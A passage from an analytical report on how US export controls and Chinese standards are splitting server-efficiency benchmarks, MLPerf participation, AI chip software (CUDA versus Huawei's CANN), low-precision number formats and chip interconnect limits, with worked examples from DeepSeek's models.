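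China has kept BenchSEE. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 43630-2023* (2023), a mandatory standard for ordinary servers with one or two processors, came out in December 2023 and took effect in January 2025. It has one set of grades for servers with processors made at 14 nanometres or above, or without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and another for servers with more advanced processors. EUV machines print the finest features on leading chips, and export controls keep them out of China.

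The 2023 draft gives these minimum BenchSEE scores for a rack server with two processors:

| Grade | Processor made at 14 nm or above, or without EUV | Processor made below 14 nm with EUV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 (minimum for sale) | 15 | 25 |

A server that scores 30 would therefore get the top grade if its processor was made without EUV, and the bottom grade if it used an advanced foreign one. The draft does not explain this difference in grading, and SERT has no equivalent. It looks like a way to shield domestic processors from a disadvantage that export controls helped create.

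The Chinese rules leave some room for SERT. The draft would let a maker use the ISO/IEC tool if its server could not run BenchSEE. The energy-label catalogue, *中华人民共和国实行能源效率标识的产品目录（第十七批）*, has required labels on new servers since 1 December 2025. China's National Development and Reform Commission and its market regulator issued it jointly, according to SESEC's *China Releases 17th Batch of Energy Efficiency Labeling Product Catalogue* (2025), from Europe's standards representative in China. The catalogue also accepts results from the ISO/IEC tool, but any server tested that way must carry grade 3, the lowest, however well it performs, so a maker that wants a better grade has to use BenchSEE.

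The cost of double testing is unclear. SPEC says a common test saves manufacturers significant sums but gives no figure. Machine time is probably a small part of the cost, since the longest BenchSEE runs at Queen Mary took about two hours. Laboratories, staff and paperwork are likely to cost more. China requires manufacturers to register each model separately, with up to three configurations per model, although similar models can share a test report.

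Chinese exporters also face duplicate testing. xFusion's *ErP report of 2288 V8 CN25XY4Y* (2025) records a test of one of the Chinese company's servers using the European method, EN 303 470. To get a grade above 3 for the same model in China, xFusion also needs a BenchSEE result.

ITIF reports that Huawei and the Chinese government lobbied the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) to accept BenchSEE alongside SERT in the European rules, arguing that SERT discriminated against companies that could not join SPEC. Accepting both tools would have spared Chinese makers the second test. The lobbying had apparently not changed the method by late 2025, when xFusion's test still used the first version of EN 303 470, from 2019.

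### How MLPerf works and who still takes part

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members. One part measures training, and another measures inference, the running of a finished model.

To submit an inference result, a company runs one of the benchmark's models on its own hardware. In the "closed" division everyone uses the same reference model, while the "open" division allows other models. The company can tune its software for speed, but the output must still reach a set accuracy. Other participants review the submissions before MLCommons publishes them. MLCommons also separates systems that customers can buy from previews and research machines.

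Training results measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Because training times vary by chance, each company repeats the run, drops the fastest and slowest times and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining uncertainty at roughly 2.5 per cent for image tasks and 5 per cent for the others.

MLCommons publishes the names of the submitters in each round. The table compares the number of companies based in mainland China on four of these lists: the 2021 inference list, two lists from late 2025 reproduced in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* and *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), and the June 2026 training list.

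| Round | Date | All submitters | Chinese submitters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference v1.1 | September 2021 | 20 | 4 (Alibaba, Inspur, Lenovo, Nettrix) |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | 27 | 1 (Lenovo) |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | 20 | 1 (Lenovo) |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | 24 | 0 |

The fall is large, but four lists cannot show when each company left. Companies also often enter one type of test and skip the other, so Lenovo's absence in June 2026 may mean nothing. MLCommons released a newer inference round, v6.1, on 16 September 2026, but *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) covers only the entries from AMD and its partners, so it does not show whether a Chinese company took part.

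The best-known Chinese chip result came in September 2022, a week after the US government told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their top AI chips to China. Reuters reported that new MLPerf data supported a claim by Biren, a Shanghai start-up, that its latest chip had beaten one of the banned ones. David Kanter, a founder of MLCommons, called the result "pretty impressive". The tests measured only speed on image processing and language tasks, and analysts told Reuters that Biren would still need software that could compete with Nvidia's CUDA.

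Neither Huawei nor any other Chinese chipmaker appears in the four lists. Buyers comparing a Huawei Ascend chip with an Nvidia one must rely mostly on data sheets, company papers and outside estimates. A data sheet gives a chip's peak speed but not how much of that speed the chip reaches with a real model, and competitors have not checked the peak figure.

Even MLPerf results are hard to compare. In the April 2026 inference round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026). But anyone can look up what each company ran.

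Chinese chipmakers seem to have left the MLCommons benchmark, but it now includes Chinese AI models, which American chipmakers are competing to run fastest. MLCommons added DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, and the September 2026 round included Wan 2.2, a video model from Alibaba.

### Why Chinese companies left MLPerf

No Chinese company in these sources explains its absence, so any account of the motives is inference.

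The Entity List probably explains part of it. BIS listed Inspur's parent group in March 2023, Biren in October 2023, and Nettrix and several Inspur companies in March 2025. MLPerf's code is public, so listed companies can run the tests themselves. Submitting results is riskier, because the review involves unpublished technical details and some of the reviewers work for American companies. The standards exemption might cover these exchanges, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against submitting. But Alibaba was not on the Entity List when it missed the September 2025 round, so listing can't be the whole explanation.

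Lack of chips is a good explanation for the server makers' absence. Companies such as Inspur had mostly entered machines built around Nvidia chips. From October 2022 they could not lawfully buy the best ones for use in China, and results from a cut-down version would have compared poorly with an American competitor's. This doesn't explain why companies that design their own chips stay away.

A chip designer may prefer secrecy because BIS can use a published result to estimate roughly how good a chip is, and the result may draw attention to the factory that made it. BIS added Biren to the Entity List 13 months after the company's MLPerf success, but nothing in the public record connects the two.

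Commercial choice may matter as much as any of this. Preparing an entry takes skilled engineers, and a company has little reason to publish a result that makes it look slow. According to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google entered none of its own chips in the September 2025 inference round and left its newest chip out of the April 2026 round. Chinese chipmakers gain even less from a good score if they sell mainly to Chinese customers, who have limited access to Nvidia's best products anyway.

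Some Chinese engineers also object to MLPerf on technical grounds. SESEC describes a Chinese AI server testing specification whose drafters judged MLPerf and several other benchmarks, including Chinese ones, inadequate. That would be a reason to write another test even without export controls.

### Whether the SERT split can be reversed

The legal obstacle to sharing SERT disappeared years ago. In June 2025, SPEC invited listed companies to return and said they could license SERT, receive updates and help develop it (SPEC, 2025). SPEC attributed this to a rule change in late 2022 and did not mention the broader July 2024 exemption. ITIF wrote in 2023 that SPEC had already told Huawei and the others they could rejoin, but that none had.

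Huawei and Sugon still seem to be staying away from SPEC. Neither was in any group on its August 2026 member list. The only mainland Chinese member of the International Standards Group was IEIT Systems, the server maker formerly called Inspur, which had belonged since SPEC formed the group and so was not a returning member. ByteDance, Alibaba and ZTE belonged to groups that work on other benchmarks, so Chinese industry as a whole has not withdrawn from SPEC.

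Huawei has little reason to rejoin. It can now license SERT for its exports without membership, and in China it has a test it helped design. China issued its mandatory standard more than a year after BIS extended the exemption to software, but by then BenchSEE was finished and companies had invested in it. If BIS had written the 2022 exemption in 2019, CNIS would have had a much weaker case for starting BenchSEE.

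Going back to SERT would be technically simple. China could let servers tested with SERT earn any grade, and laboratories could run both tools on the same machines and publish how the scores compare. But China would have to set grades on the SERT scale, and either recreate the easier track for processors made without EUV or give it up. BenchSEE began as a replacement for a tool that Huawei couldn't get, but it now gives the Chinese government control over which servers count as efficient, and lifting the American restriction wouldn't remove that control.

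A compromise could put both tools in one international standard. Makers might then need only one test, but buyers still could not compare scores from the two tools. ITIF expected Huawei and the Chinese government to ask for this compromise at ISO/IEC, whose *Information technology — Data centres — Server energy effectiveness metric* (2020) came up for periodic review in July 2025.

The same problem could arise with AI servers. ETSI's *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for heterogeneous servers* (2025), written jointly with the International Telecommunication Union, sets out a method for measuring the energy efficiency of servers that contain AI chips. It specifies three training and three inference tasks and gives the two groups equal weight. It requires "a server EE testing tool" to run the tasks but does not name specific software. Laboratories in Shenzhen and Texas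 could therefore both follow the standard and give the same server different scores.

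## Chip software and number formats

The servers in Shenzhen and Texas might also need different software to run the same AI model. A model runs on a chip through several layers of code, and American and Chinese chips share only the upper layers. The lower layers, called chip software, are the compilers, libraries and drivers that turn an AI program into instructions for a particular chip. A Chinese laboratory that stops using Nvidia chips must rewrite more code if its own program relies more directly on these lower layers.

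### From a PyTorch model to the chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta started and an independent foundation now runs. A line of PyTorch code that multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights is identical for every make of chip. The developer only has to name the device, "cuda" for an Nvidia chip or "npu" for a Huawei Ascend.

When a line of PyTorch code runs an operation, the PyTorch framework passes the job to a back end, the code that connects it to one make of chip. The back end starts a kernel, a small program that performs a single operation on the chip. Chipmakers supply ready-made kernels for common operations. Developers write their own for unusual ones, and the chipmaker's compiler turns these into instructions for the chip. If the model is too big for one chip, a separate library carries results between chips.

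| Layer | Nvidia chip | Huawei Ascend chip | Shared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | Yes |
| Back end | Built into PyTorch | Huawei's plug-in | Same interface, separate code |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS and other Nvidia libraries | CANN libraries | No |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C++ | AscendC | No, but Triton and TileLang work on both |
| Compiler | NVCC | BiSheng | No |
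| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | No |

A developer who needs only common operations can stay in the first two rows and change very little, but developers of new model designs usually can't. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that PyTorch alone would have broken the design into hundreds of small operations. DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with their own kernels, so they had to work in the layers that the two makes of chip do not share.

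### CUDA and CANN

CUDA covers everything in the Nvidia column below the back end. It is free, but its licence forbids developers to translate its compiled output for other makers' chips. AMD offers a tool that converts CUDA source code for its own chips, though the converted code still needs tuning. TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?* therefore slightly overstates Nvidia's control when it says the company has blocked every effort to bring CUDA to other hardware through translation layers.

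Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open the code, and a month later Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) introduced a technical steering committee for it. Tech-Now's *Huawei's Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei planned to publish most of CANN by the end of the year, but only the interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set. In February 2026 a Huawei manager said that Huawei had finished opening the code and that Ascend had 4 million developers, but not how many of them were active, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Huawei then opened part of the compiler as well, as Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reported in August 2026.

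Huawei has also made its chips easier to program for people who know CUDA. In CUDA, the programmer writes what one thread does and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. On older Ascend chips, the programmer moves blocks of data into small on-chip memories and applies each instruction to a whole block, so CUDA code has no line-by-line equivalent. The Ascend 950 generation, which arrived in 2026, also supports the thread style. In this respect, Huawei is following the de facto standard that the controls were meant to keep from its customers. Reuters, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Chinese technology firms planned to use the new chip more widely, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA.

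### Software that works on both

Several projects try to spare developers from having to choose one make of chip. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets them write a kernel once in a Python-like language and compile it for different chips. TileLang, which began at Peking University, is similar but gives them more control over the hardware. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence maintains FlagOS, open-source software that includes a library of Triton kernels for Nvidia's chips and several Chinese makes. An engineer from the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon was due to speak about making PyTorch device-independent at a PyTorch conference in Shanghai in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation.

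A kernel written in a shared language such as Triton tends to run correctly but slowly on Huawei's Ascend chips. While adapting DeepSeek V4, engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute rewrote four Triton kernels in Huawei's AscendC, and the new versions ran 1.9 to 7.5 times as fast (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). In the most extreme cases, the Triton version had split the work into 4,096 pieces, while the AscendC version gave each of the chip's 48 cores several rows at a time. Better compilers should narrow the gap, but for now a team that cares about cost ends up writing kernels for the particular chip.

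Compatibility software works better at higher levels of the software stack. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models to many users, can run on Ascend chips through a plug-in. The burden is mostly maintenance, because whenever vLLM changes its interfaces, the plug-in's maintainers have to adapt their code and find out which tests have broken. They have given some of this work to an AI agent, according to vLLM's log for the plug-in.

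### What porting involves

The first job is rewriting kernels. When the Shenzhen team ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips with an openly available recipe, the model's arithmetic used 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak speed. Communication between chips took up 52 per cent of the time, and much of the rest went on moving data. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, more than half of which finished in under 20 millionths of a second. The team merged one small function's 5,376 recorded operations into 896, which cut the time they took from 1.48 seconds to 0.17.

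After many such changes, and a new division of the work among the chips, utilisation rose from about 11.7 per cent to 34.22 per cent. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100, though that model has a simpler structure.

The engineers also have to show that the ported model gives the right answers, which is difficult because rounding makes results depend on the order of the steps. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, while adding 2 once gives 2,050. Two correct kernels can therefore give different results, and small differences may grow over a long calculation. DeepSeek built its kernels so that they could match hand-written CUDA versions bit for bit when needed, which makes CUDA the reference even for some code meant to run on other hardware.

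Some faults produce plausible but wrong output instead of a crash. *ds4 ascend*, one programmer's port of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the Ascend chip, compares each stage of the calculation with the same stage on an ordinary processor. The comparison helped expose a kernel that was reading a table after the program had freed the table's memory. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes a comparable mistake by Nvidia's engineers on their own chips. One of Nvidia's serving programs assumed a layer width of 4,096, but V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. Somebody had removed the check that caught the mismatch, and the default settings corrupted the output for more than a week.

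Scale is a further problem in training, because one faulty chip can halt thousands. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 128 would have one roughly every 16 days. The Shenzhen team's smooth run of 800 training steps on 128 Ascend chips is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how reliably a cluster a hundred times larger would run.

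### Chinese models on Ascend chips

Developers have had far more success running finished models on Ascend than training new ones. *DEEPSERVE* (2025) describes a system that had served models to customers from a large Ascend cluster for more than a year. Training results in 2025 were mixed. Huawei reported that it had trained its own Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent utilisation. But in August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend, met persistent technical problems even with Huawei engineers on hand, and gone back to Nvidia for training. That account came from unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Huawei knowing its own chip better than an outside developer does.

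The clearest sign of progress is how soon after its release a new model runs properly. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA ran them properly on the first day. With V4 in April 2026, both CUDA and CANN did, according to Shan and colleagues, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic from Huawei chips from the start. AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user on the first day. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mainly by writing proper kernels. Huawei did better than AMD because it had worked with DeepSeek before the release. American companies can buy AMD's chips freely, so export controls do not explain a good part of the difficulty of leaving CUDA.

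In June 2026 a team including Huawei completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a Shenzhen government post cited by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. It is a step beyond serving a finished model to users, but pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, is a harder test of the chips.

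DeepSeek's latest figures come from the newer Ascend 950. During two hours of normal service, V4.1 Flash typically began its answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens per second for each request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Those are good speeds for any chip. However, DeepSeek chose the two hours, most of the input was already cached, and DeepSeek gave no comparable result for an Nvidia chip.

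DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend chips as the core training hardware for its V5 model (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources cited by STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. A successful run would remove the strongest technical reason for Chinese laboratories to keep their training code on CUDA.

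DeepSeek still supports Nvidia's software. It tested one important V4 kernel on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but at first published only the CUDA version. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its kernel libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain this release as a trade, because DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and Huawei lacks a leading laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027. But the serving code that DeepSeek published on 1 December supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips from the same repository. For now, DeepSeek is maintaining both platforms, and foreign developers can use its work on either.

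### When a second platform is worth supporting

Few developers are as closely tied to Huawei as DeepSeek. For an ordinary software company, the decision comes down to whether the extra customers will pay for the port. It should support a second platform if

s × N × v × T > F + U × T

N is the number of potential customers, s is the share of them who can use only the second platform, and v is the yearly value of each such customer to the company. F is the cost of the port, U is the yearly cost of maintaining it, and T is the number of years the company looks ahead. The share s excludes customers who have both kinds of chip, because they will buy the existing version anyway.

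Suppose a company has 1,000 potential customers in China, each worth $4,000 a year. Porting its software to Ascend chips costs $600,000, plus $200,000 a year in upkeep, and the company plans three years ahead. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Situation | Customers with only Ascend chips | Gain over three years | Cost over three years | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
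| Nvidia chips on open sale | 3% | $360,000 | $1,200,000 | Don't port |
| Sales ban | 40% | $4,800,000 | $1,200,000 | Port |
| Ban lifted, port already written | 7% | $840,000 | $600,000 (upkeep only) | Keep the port |

The ban raises s, the share of customers who have no alternative, without changing how much customers can spend or what a port costs. In this example, the company needs a share of 10 per cent to start a port, because the $1.2 million it must recover is a tenth of what all the customers would bring in over three years ($12 million). Once it has paid for the port, a share of 5 per cent covers the upkeep. If the share then fell to 7 per cent, the company would have no reason to drop the port, although it would not have started one at that share. A short ban can therefore have lasting effects if it lasts long enough for companies to write the ports.

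Partial access to Nvidia chips, through smuggling or rental, keeps s down, and so does the hope of a licence. If the company sees an even chance that sales will resume, and expects a share of 15 per cent with the ban and 3 per cent without it, the average is 9 per cent, so it waits. Chinese government pressure to buy domestic chips raises s in the same way as an American ban, so a new Ascend port doesn't by itself show which government caused it. Demand for Nvidia remains strong, however. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia cards. Although these were not orders, they suggest that many developers would choose CUDA if they could.

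Porting is also getting cheaper. Huawei can write the code for important projects itself, so the developer no longer bears F, and AMD does the same even though no ban pushes it to. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes adapting CUDA-based software to Ascend as slow to bring returns and presents DeepSeek's code as a shortcut for others. AI agents may matter even more. The Shenzhen team's agent tuned 14 smaller Ascend operations in a single campaign and roughly doubled their speed on average. Easier porting weakens Nvidia's hold, but it also makes fragmentation less harmful, because a developer who can have software rewritten in a week cares less about whether two platforms are compatible.

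American developers also take a legal risk if they test their software on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using the chips could itself break US rules. As a result, Chinese engineers do most of the Ascend work, even in projects with members in both countries.

### Numbers that share a scale

Software can compensate for many differences between chips, but it can't compensate for a missing number format without losing speed. A format defines how a string of bits represents a number, and it speeds up calculations only if the chip's circuits handle it directly. Shorter numbers save memory as well as time, so AI developers have moved from 16 bits towards 8 and 4.

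An 8-bit number in the common E4M3 format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the size, and three for the mantissa, which sets the precision. The largest value it can hold is 448. The 4-bit E2M1 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Chips make such a short list useful by storing a block of numbers with one scale that multiplies them all.

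Suppose a block contains 0.70, −0.35, 0.20 and 0.02, with a scale of one eighth. Dividing by the scale gives 5.6, −2.8, 1.6 and 0.16. The nearest values on the list are 6, −3, 1.5 and 0, so the chip later reads back 0.75, −0.375, 0.1875 and 0. The three larger values stay close to the originals, but the smallest becomes zero. One unusually large value can turn others in its block to zero in this way, which is the main reason 4-bit training is hard.

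The scale takes up space too. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, issued its MX specification in 2023 with support from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others. It gives each block of 32 numbers one 8-bit scale, so the 8-bit version, MXFP8, needs

(32 × 8 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 bits per value

The 4-bit version, MXFP4, needs 4.25 by the same calculation. Nvidia's own NVFP4 attaches an 8-bit scale to every 16 numbers:

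(16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per value

The extra quarter of a bit per value improves accuracy because fewer numbers share a scaling factor with each large one. For a trillion values, it adds about 31 gigabytes.

A chip that does not support a model's number format can still run the model, but it may need more memory or extra processing. DeepSeek published R1 in 8-bit numbers, which Huawei's Ascend 910B does not support. BestHub's *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B* explains that users had to convert the model to 16 bits, which raised its size to about 1.4 terabytes and required 32 cards. Older American chips also lack some formats. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), AMD's MI250 has no 4-bit matrix circuits, so it must unpack V4's 4-bit weights while the model runs.

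### Which formats follow a shared specification

| Format | Defined by | Values per scale | Bits per value | Shared specification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MXFP8 | OCP | 32 | 8.25 | Yes |
| MXFP4 | OCP | 32 | 4.25 | Yes |
| NVFP4 | Nvidia | 16 | 4.5 | Same 4-bit values as MXFP4, different scale |
| HiFloat8 | Huawei | No block scale | 8 | No |
| HiFloat4 | Huawei | 64 | 4.5 | No |
| DeepSeek's 2025 format | DeepSeek | 128 or more | About 8.06 or less | Same kind of scale as MX, larger blocks |

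DeepSeek prepared for Chinese chips by adopting part of the MX specification, which American companies had written. In August 2025 the company said that its V3.1 model used "UE8M0 FP8", a format meant for domestic chips that would soon appear. The format looked like the start of a Chinese standard, and investors rushed into Chinese chip shares. "UE8M0" means that the scale is unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa, which makes it a plain power of two. The MX specification uses exactly this scale, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it.

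DeepSeek has since explained a similar choice openly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that other 4-bit formats were more accurate in the company's tests, but that it chose the shared MXFP4 format for one part of the model's attention mechanism to support as many makes of chip as possible. For the model's stored memory of a conversation, DeepSeek adapted Nvidia's NVFP4. The chip converts those values back to a longer format before multiplying them, so it needs no special circuits and compatibility doesn't suffer. DeepSeek made both choices despite being a Chinese company with strong political reasons to favour a domestic format.

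Huawei's formats are substantially different. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) describes an 8-bit format whose fields vary in length, giving values of ordinary size three bits of precision and very large or very small ones a single bit. The format covers 38 powers of two, nearly as many as the usual 16-bit format, so it can work without a scale for each block. HiFloat4 uses blocks of 64 values, each with three levels of scale that take 32 bits in total. Its block size matches the 64 multiplications that one unit of an Ascend chip performs together, whereas NVFP4 would split the same work into four groups. Huawei therefore had an ordinary engineering reason to create its own format, and Nvidia had similar reasons for creating its own.

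A private format also needs its own training methods. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the same models in three 4-bit formats, HiFloat4, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Random rounding was necessary with MXFP4 but made HiFloat4 worse, and NVFP4 failed to train without an additional scale for each whole table of numbers. Their best HiFloat4 results were slightly better than those for the other two formats, but the researchers work for Huawei, their largest model had 30 billion parameters, and they simulated the arithmetic because no Ascend chip yet ran HiFloat4 or MXFP4 directly. The ranking matters less than the differences in method, which mean that a laboratory changing formats has to work out its training recipe again, even if the model code stays the same.

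When Huawei announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025, it listed the shared MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats alongside its own HiFloat8. Nvidia likewise supports MX as well as its own NVFP4. A developer who wants a model to run on both companies' chips can therefore publish it in MX and accept some loss of accuracy, while one who wants the best result on one company's chips has a reason to use that company's own format.

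The IEEE's P3109 working group is drafting a broader standard for short numbers in machine learning, much as IEEE 754 did for longer ones, and in 2025 it was still publishing interim reports. The group defines a family of formats by length and precision, and specifies how arithmetic on them should round. Its 8-bit formats have one zero and one code for "not a number", while the OCP's E4M3 has two of each, so the same eight bits can mean different things under the two specifications. The exemption for standards work probably lets American engineers discuss this work with Huawei. Timing is the harder problem, because the OCP, Nvidia and Huawei formats are already built into chips, and a software update can't change those circuits.

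## Links between chips, memory and instruction sets

The links between chips are just as hard to change once a factory has built them. In October 2022, a US export rule limited the speed of these links, and Nvidia responded by slowing them on the chips it sold to China. This is the clearest case of an export control directly changing a technical parameter. It did not create a rival standard, though, because the slower chips used the same kind of link as the originals.

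### Why large models need connected chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes. The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the parameters takes nine chips, and training needs more memory for corrections and intermediate results. Time is an even bigger constraint. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or roughly 300 years on a single chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished the run in under two months.

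Chips working on the same model must exchange results, and how much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. Engineers can give groups of chips different text to learn from and combine the groups' corrections after each step. They can also place different layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along. A third method, tensor parallelism, splits individual multiplications among several chips, which must combine their partial results in every layer.

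DeepSeek-V3 creates further traffic between chips because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one more expert that handles every token. The experts sit on different chips, so a token's data must travel to them and back at each of these layers.

Slow links leave chips waiting. If a training step needs C seconds of calculation and M seconds of communication, then

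time without overlap = C + M

best possible time with overlap = the larger of C and M

For DeepSeek-V3, computation and communication took about the same time, so without overlap the chips would have spent about half their time waiting. Perfect overlap would keep them busy, but any slowdown in communication would leave them idle part of the time. If the links were half as fast, communication would take twice as long as computation, and the chips would be idle half the time even with perfect overlap.

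Link speed also limits how fast a finished model can answer. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, consider an idealised system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 megabytes

A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes about 121 microseconds to move this data. The chip alternates between two batches, so each of the 61 layers takes 242 microseconds, and a user gets at most one token every 14.8 milliseconds, or about 67 a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of the links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, the maximum rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. The calculation ignores delays and most of the computing, so real systems are slower.

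### The limit on link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the 2022 limit of 600 gigabytes a second by counting traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to memory. It used the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure.

The H100's NVLink connections, which join it to nearby Nvidia chips, carry 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut this to 400 for the H800. PCI Express added about 128, but the total stayed below the main control's threshold of 600, so Nvidia avoided that control without reducing the chip's processing speed. The H800 fell into a lower category, for chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes a second. BIS controlled that category only for anti-terrorism reasons, so Chinese companies that were not listed could generally buy the chip freely.

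In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its test of link speed (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. The H800 now needed a licence because of its processing performance alone. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite compromise, with a much slower processor but links at the full 900 gigabytes a second.

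In April 2025, link speed again became a test for whether a chip needed an export licence. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement for the H20 also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips could end up in a supercomputer, where the links between chips matter most.

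| Date | Test for link speed | Nvidia's main chip for China | Its NVLink speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 600 GB/s, together with processing performance | H800 | 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | None | H20 | 900 GB/s |
| April 2025 | The H20's own speed | H20, with a licence | 900 GB/s |
| January 2026 | None among the limits for case-by-case review | H200, with a licence | 900 GB/s |

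### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

Each server in DeepSeek's cluster had eight H800s, connected by NVLink. InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, connected the servers. NVLink could nominally carry 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 160 in practice. Each InfiniBand card could carry 50 gigabytes a second.

The engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches of work into the model from both ends, so a chip can process one batch while sending data for another. They also sent data to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

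DeepSeek's most elaborate measure changed the model itself. A token's eight experts could have been on eight different servers, which would have required eight transfers over InfiniBand. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside, so each token needs at most four InfiniBand transfers. Managing the traffic took up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent.

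The export rule explains only part of this engineering, because it slowed NVLink and left InfiniBand alone. The near-equal split between calculation and communication came from traffic between servers, which an H100 cluster with the same network would also have had. Limiting each token to four servers makes sense on the H100 too, since the gap between its NVLink and InfiniBand speeds is even wider. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight InfiniBand cards in each server as compensation for slow NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is easier to trace to the rule. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so the time it lost to the rule is unknown.

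The number of chips may have mattered more than the links between them. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

The workaround also tied DeepSeek more closely to Nvidia. Its engineers wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, a language one level below CUDA that works only with Nvidia's chips. This made the H800 faster but also made it harder to move to Huawei's chips later. An export control that weakens a product without removing it from the market can therefore strengthen a de facto standard, at least for a while.

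### Who controls the link specifications

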